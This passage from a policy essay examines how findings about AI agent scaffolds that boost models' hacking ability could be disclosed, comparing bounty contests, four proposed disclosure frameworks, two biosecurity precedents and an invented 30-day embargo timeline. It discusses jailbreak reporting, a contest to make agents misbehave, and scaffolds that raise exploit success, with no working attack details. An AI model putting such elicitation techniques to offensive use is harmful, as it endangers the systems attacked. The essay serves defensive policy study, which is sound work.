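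CAI finished in about the top 5% of the first contest and the top 10% of the second. Petrov and Volkov concluded that open competition could complement evaluators' own work, and proposed "elicitation bounties" as a cheap way to track what AI can do.

The first contest is weak evidence for this, because Palisade's lightly adapted Claude Code solved as many puzzles as the best outside entry. Cyber Apocalypse is better evidence, because CAI solved four times as many puzzles there as Palisade's best agent. This was partly because about two-thirds of the puzzles required connecting to another machine, which Palisade's scaffolds weren't designed to do. An evaluator would want a bounty to attract outside entries that expose gaps like this.

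Such a bounty might also cost more than Palisade's $7,500 prize pool. CAI's builders would have earned only $15 an hour even if they had won all of it. Rethink Priorities found that ordinary bug bounties attract roughly one participant for every $50 in prizes. At that rate, Palisade's contest would have drawn about 150 people, but only five outside AI teams entered. They probably came for the publicity or out of curiosity, and someone with a valuable private scaffold would need a stronger incentive to disclose it.

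Rethink Priorities had suggested much larger prizes, of up to $1 million. An independent body would define a dangerous capability and pay anyone who got a publicly available model to show more of that capability than the labs' testing partners had found. A precise target matters, judging by a contest OpenAI ran in 2022 for feedback on ChatGPT. It drew 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher thought none of the entries had taught OpenAI anything important, and mainly blamed the contest's design.

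Precise targets also make it easier to handle more entries than any group of maintainers could read. In Palisade's contests, each puzzle hid a string of text that the agent had to recover, so a computer could check the answer. A contest that AISI funded, in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave, handled 1.8 million attempts and paid $171,800 in prizes, according to Gray Swan, the company that ran it.

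Palisade's contest seems to have done more to inform the public than to spread techniques. Entrants ran their own agents, so they could compete without handing over their code. The results reached a wider audience through articles such as The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*. The published notes on Imperturbable's design mostly contained general advice, such as stopping the model from guessing answers. One team came from a frontier AI lab, and Petrov and Volkov don't describe its scaffold.

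But attackers can also use a leaderboard to see which scaffold is worth copying, and CAI's scaffold was already open. Prizes may encourage more people to build hacking agents. An organiser could keep the best entries private and require winners to give their code to an evaluator, who could test it on other models. These rules would make start-ups even less likely to enter. Rethink Priorities also doubted that public bounties would stay worthwhile as AI became more capable, and recommended that organisers review the danger every year and end the bounties if it grew too great.

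## What disclosure rules have been proposed, and how would they treat a new scaffold?

Since 2024, researchers have proposed at least four sets of rules for reporting dangers in AI systems, but none deals mainly with scaffolds that outsiders build. One covers dangerous capabilities, chiefly those that labs find in their own models, one covers jailbreaks, and two cover flaws in general. Any of them could cover a scaffold with changes to what counts as reportable and when the embargo ends. The embargo terms would have to change because the rules tend to assume that somebody can fix the problem. Biologists have already had to decide what to publish when there may be no fix, and two of their cases turned out very differently.

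### Who reports, and to whom

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by O'Brien, Ee and four colleagues, proposes a clearinghouse inside the US government. Anyone who finds evidence of a dangerous capability sends it to the model's developer and to a government coordinator. The coordinator identifies the type of danger and forwards the report to a working group. In one of the paper's examples, CISA leads the group on cyberattacks. Each group of agencies, companies and civil society organisations checks the finding and plans a response. If a threat could kill hundreds of people or more, the president and the National Security Council take over.

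Congress would require the developers of the most advanced models to report. Everyone else could report voluntarily, and labs should give independent researchers a clear way to do so. If the government never creates the office, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* (Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee, 2024) suggests that an independent coordinator could do the job, at MITRE or at the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. The coordinator might need protection from antitrust claims because it would pass information between competitors.

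Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose two stages. Labs would first open public channels for reporting jailbreaks and publish the criteria they use to grade them. In the medium term, an independent clearinghouse would take in the reports, check each submitter's identity, grade each jailbreak on a standard scale, and ask outside specialists to confirm that the model's answers are as dangerous as they look. After alerting the labs and government bodies, it would help the labs share fixes, for example by hosting data for training classifiers. When the embargo ended, it would help the finder publish with credit and pay them a bounty funded by the labs. It would also publish how long each model took to fix, which would put some pressure on slow labs.

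FLARE-AI, a reporting tool from Longpre and colleagues, has no gatekeeper. It builds on a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, which informed its very broad scope for reports. The tool stores no reports itself, and if a finder names a particular model, it adds that model's developer to the recipients the finder chose. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar system in which organisations would choose which reports to receive by subscribing to tags at a coordination centre. Meta might get every report tagged "Llama 3.3", and a government agency every report on cybersecurity.

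Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, keep the vendor as the first recipient but let the finder appeal any rejection to a panel of independent adjudicators. The finder sends examples of the model's inputs and outputs. The vendor checks that the examples support the report, then decides whether the behaviour falls outside what it said the model was for. It can also reject the report because the examples are unrepresentative.

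| Proposal | Who reports, and to whom | What triggers a report | Embargo | Who decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Leading labs must and others may, to the developer and a government coordinator | A capability that seriously threatens security or public safety | As much time as possible for defenders | Not assigned |
| Barton-Cooper and Gleave | Anyone who passes an identity check, to an independent clearinghouse | A jailbreak | "Reasonable time to fix" | The finder, with the clearinghouse's help |
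| Longpre and colleagues | Anyone, to recipients they choose | Any flaw, hazard, vulnerability or incident | None built in | The finder |
| Cattell and colleagues | Any user, to the vendor and then an appeal panel | Behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits | No fixed length, though their example took 90 days | The finder, in that example |

In the example with a 90-day embargo, Google researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT to OpenAI and published it after the 90 days ended.

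### What would have to change for a scaffold

O'Brien and colleagues designed their reports around tests that labs run. A report would list the tests and results, the computing power used to train the model, and the lab's plans for reducing the danger. An outsider doesn't know most of this. The report would leave out training and fine-tuning techniques, because labs might hold back if they risked losing trade secrets, and because agencies shouldn't collect information on how to achieve a capability. But a new scaffold is itself a technique, and an agency that received only the score couldn't test other models with it. The rules would need an exception for outsiders' techniques, perhaps with the code going to an evaluator and only the results to the coordinator.

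O'Brien and colleagues list how the system should deal with capabilities that come from scaffolding as an open question, and they suggest that the coordinator could take reports on scaffolds later. In one of their two invented scenarios, academics use scaffolding and fine-tuning to bring out a dangerous capability in a biological design tool, but they are testing the tool before its release, so the developer can still restrict it. The plan depends on attackers either not knowing about a capability or not having a model that has it, so with an open-weight model it depends entirely on attackers not knowing.

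The clearinghouse for jailbreaks would need a new trigger for disclosure, since many scaffolds don't bypass any safeguard. It would also have to alert more people, because the "affected labs" could be every lab with a capable model, and companies that host open-weight models or make security software may be able to do more than the labs. The embargo would need a fixed end date, since a fix may never come.

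Cattell and colleagues propose rules that judge a flaw against the model card, in which the maker describes what a model is for and what its limits are, so a scaffold that makes a model better at its job would not count as a flaw. They point out that the card for one of Mistral's open models is too sparse for their process, because Mistral released the model for others to build on. The rules could cover scaffolds with a small addition to the card, if makers had to state how well the model did on dangerous tasks with the best scaffold their testers had. An outsider whose scaffold scored much higher could then report that the card was wrong.

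Their appeal panel would suit scaffolds well, because a lab could respond to a report by saying that its own private scaffold already performs as well, and the finder could not check. The adjudicators could settle the matter by looking at the lab's confidential results without publishing them. Cattell and colleagues also want vendors to keep the evidence from each accepted report and rerun it regularly. If a lab reran a reported scaffold on each new model, it would learn whether the technique had become redundant or more dangerous.

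FLARE-AI needs the fewest changes to cover a new scaffold. On its form, the finder first answers whether the problem has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. For a new hacking scaffold, the answers would be no, yes and no. But the finder also sets the length of the embargo, and may not know what length is reasonable.

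*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) recommends that scaffold builders publish a safety review covering which actions the scaffold will refuse, which it can't reliably refuse, and how other people might modify it. It also recommends that builders test the scaffold on at least two models, so that readers can separate what the scaffold adds from what the model can do on its own. Academic publishers, under the same proposal, would require a threat analysis with every submission. Most of these duties apply at publication, so they would help readers judge a scaffold but wouldn't give a lab or a security company time to prepare.

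*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes four levels of disclosure for publishing evidence without the dangerous part. At the second level, a researcher shares prompts or test records only with vetted people who will try to repeat the work. At the third, the researcher announces that some material is restricted and why, then releases it once the risk has fallen or a mitigation exists. The paper compares this to drug companies, which publish trial protocols and side-effect data without publishing how to make the drug. A third-level notice would have improved on the Illinois group's open-ended secrecy, because readers would have known what had to happen before the prompts were released.

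Few researchers follow such rules. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviewed 54 papers on AI agents for hacking. Half came with public source code or prompts, and only three teams had contacted the model's provider about the dangerous capabilities they observed. Thirty-one papers acknowledged that the work could be misused, and seven of those teams took a specific countermeasure, such as reporting what they found, restricting access or giving defenders advice about language models. A rule that only asks researchers to write about the risks may therefore change very little.

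### Two cases from biology

In 2011, two research teams reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't pass from person to person. If somebody had used the papers to make a strain that spread between people, no vendor could have issued a patch, as vendors can for software flaws.

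The results were public before anyone reviewed the papers. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the teams, had described them at a conference in Malta in September, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". In December, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish only after removing the details others would need to repeat the work. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reports that the vote was unanimous, and that the board thought possible benefits such as better vaccines didn't justify the risk. Authorised researchers were still supposed to get the full details.

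The board changed its mind within months. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, recounts that in March 2012 it recommended full publication of revised versions of both papers, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers had agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Someone arranging an embargo on a scaffold should therefore expect experts to disagree about the danger even after seeing the work, and a short voluntary delay to become a long one.

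The US government responded by moving the decision to before the experiment, when there were no results to leak. From 2013, anyone who wanted health department funding to make H5N1 spread between mammals first had to meet seven conditions, one of which was that they expected to share the results widely. This approach would be difficult to copy for scaffolds, because even the 2024 version of the US policy covers only government-funded research, and someone with a laptop and an open-weight model can build a scaffold without a grant.

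The second case went better, mainly because the researchers could fix what they found. In late 2023, a team led by Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, began studying AI tools that design proteins. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for dangerous sequences, such as the gene for a toxin. Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat* explains that AI could redesign toxins so that most might get past this software. The study became known as the Paraphrase Project because the AI in effect reworded proteins.

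The team treated the discovery like a previously unknown software flaw. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to build and distribute patches for the screening software. *Science* published the paper in October 2025, after the patches were in wide use. The journal had rejected the first version, which was too vague for anyone to reproduce, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

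To get around this, the team sorted its data and code into tiers by how dangerous they were. A non-profit called IBBIS holds the sensitive material. Researchers who want it must say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether to approve them. Approved researchers sign an agreement that includes confidentiality terms. The plan allows material to be released once the risk falls, and another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to keep the service running.

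*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested whether the patches still worked when a redesigned gene was ordered in short pieces. Two of four patched programs reliably caught pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with no further changes, and the other two did better after upgrades. The programs check for similarity to known threats, so they would fail if AI could design working toxins that hardly resembled any known one. Current design tools seem largely unable to do that. Much of the original team also worked on the follow-up, and outsiders must apply to IBBIS for the data.

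The Paraphrase team patched the screening software rather than the design tools. The closest equivalent for a hacking scaffold is to improve the products that detect attacks. But people who want DNA usually have to order it from one of a limited number of companies, which can check every order. An attacker on the internet has no such supplier to get past, so each possible target has to defend itself. An embargo on a scaffold is therefore likely to achieve less than the Paraphrase team's ten-month embargo did.

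### One invented scaffold under the rules

Suppose a student builds a scaffold that helps an open-weight model exploit known, patched vulnerabilities. In a test of 40 such vulnerabilities on the student's own machines, the model exploits 6 with a plain scaffold and 18 with the new one. The best free scaffold, with the same token budget as the new one, gets it to 8. A hosted model exploits 14 with the plain scaffold and 20 with the new one.

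As written, the four sets of rules would treat the student very differently. O'Brien and colleagues' plan wouldn't require the student to report anything. A voluntary report could reach the cyber working group, which might have other models tested with the scaffold, but the student would get no publication date. A jailbreak clearinghouse might accept the part about the hosted model, if the scaffold got past that model's safeguards, and reject the rest. With FLARE-AI, every recipient the student picked could have the report on day 0, and the student could publish on day 1. Under Cattell and colleagues' rules, the maker of the open-weight model could reject the report as outside the model card, and the student would have to appeal.

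A combined version, with the changes described above, might run as follows. It assumes a clearinghouse that accepts scaffolds.

| Day | Who is told | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The clearinghouse | The scores, a short description and a publication date of day 30, but no code |
| 2 | An evaluator | The code, prompts and logs |
| 7 | The labs with hosted models, the maker of the open-weight model, companies that host it, and a government cyber defence office | The evaluator's results, plus the prompts and logs for labs that agree to use them only for testing and safeguards |
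| 7 | Several makers of security software | Recordings of the scaffold attacking test machines |
| 30 | The public | The scores, test conditions, failures, a general outline of the design, rules for detecting the attacks, and a notice explaining why the code is restricted |
| From 30 | Defenders and researchers who pass a check | The code |
| 120 | The public | The code if free scaffolds now do as well, or else a new review date and the reasons for it |

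The thirty-day period is a judgment call, and a finder could defend a somewhat shorter or longer one. Patches already exist for the affected software, so its maintainers don't need time to write them. The labs need a few weeks to retest their models and adjust their monitoring, and the security companies need time to get detection rules to their customers. A much longer wait would make it more likely that someone else builds a similar scaffold before disclosure.

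The publication date shouldn't depend on every recipient finishing. If one lab hasn't replied by day 30, the student publishes anyway, since the other recipients have had their allotted time. If a security company sees attackers using the same technique on day 15, the student publishes before day 30. The student might extend the embargo by a week or two for a company that is about to send out detection rules, but not for one that only asks for more time.

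The evaluator's test on day 7 could also end the case. The student might have set up the free scaffold badly, and the evaluator might find that it exploits 17 of the 40 vulnerabilities when configured properly. The new scaffold would then exploit only one more than attackers already can, and the student could publish everything that day. If a lab instead claims that its private scaffold does just as well, the appeal panel can check. Confirming the claim would show that the lab's own risk assessment was sound, but it wouldn't make publication safe, because attackers don't have the lab's scaffold.

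### Objections and replies

Critics could object that such rules give a few organisations too much power. Labs and government offices would see new attack techniques weeks before everyone else, and both might want to use them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the US government could credibly signal to other countries that it doesn't intend to turn a reported capability into a weapon. Such a signal is weaker than a legal limit, and the finder couldn't verify it.

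Splitting up the work would reduce the danger. In the invented case, the evaluator tests the code, the clearinghouse grades the result and the student controls the date, so no single organisation can bury the finding. The government office gets the results but not the code. Similarly, an expert committee at IBBIS makes decisions about access rather than the researchers, though Microsoft supplied the endowment. Somebody still has to decide who counts as a legitimate user. Any test based on an employer and a stated purpose will favour people at established institutions over a hobbyist who maintains an important piece of free software.

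That leads to the objection that defenders lose a tool they need. Some of the people the Paraphrase team consulted raised it too, urging full openness so that others could build on the work. The objection is weak for the student's scaffold, which exploits known flaws, because an administrator can usually fix those by running an ordinary scanner and installing the patches. It is much stronger for a tool that finds unknown flaws, such as AISLE's scanner, and giving a few large companies early access wouldn't answer it.

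Rules like these are also hard to enforce across borders. O'Brien and colleagues cover only the United States and leave reporting systems in China and Britain to later work. Longpre and colleagues consulted mostly North American and European organisations. But a rule can have some effect without the force of law. The journals waited for the H5N1 board's advice even though it had no power over them, and the researchers who paused their work chose to do so. Both teams had US government funding, though, and wanted to publish in leading journals, while an anonymous developer who posts code online may not want funding or publication.

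A voluntary rule could hinder some criminals even though criminals will ignore it, because many of them don't write their own scaffolds. The attackers in the NCSC's November 2026 report used frameworks that other people had built for authorised testing. If the builders of the most powerful frameworks held back their code for a while, some attackers would have to use weaker ones. This works only while nobody who ignores the rule offers an equally good framework, so a check against the best free scaffold has to come first.

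The last objection is that a disclosure rule would produce too many reports about ordinary agent research. A better way to manage an agent's memory may also make the agent better at hacking, so a broad rule could cover almost every paper on agents. O'Brien and colleagues budgeted $8 million a year and 15 staff for 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. In response to a similar worry about companies, Kraprayoon and colleagues say that only a few large developers would have to report, while others could do so voluntarily. A voluntary rule for outsiders could be even narrower, applying only to people who have tested a scaffold on a dangerous task and found that it clearly beats the best free alternative at the same budget. It would not cover a researcher who improves an agent's memory but never tests it on hacking.

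A narrow rule will miss some things. That researcher's memory system might be exactly what an attacker needs. Several experts consulted by O'Brien and colleagues also warned that danger can build up through many small improvements, none of which would raise concern on its own. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues left open how to quickly spot dangerous new techniques of this kind. Evaluators could partly address this by regularly combining the best public components and testing the result, which would catch the cumulative effect without asking every researcher to file a report.
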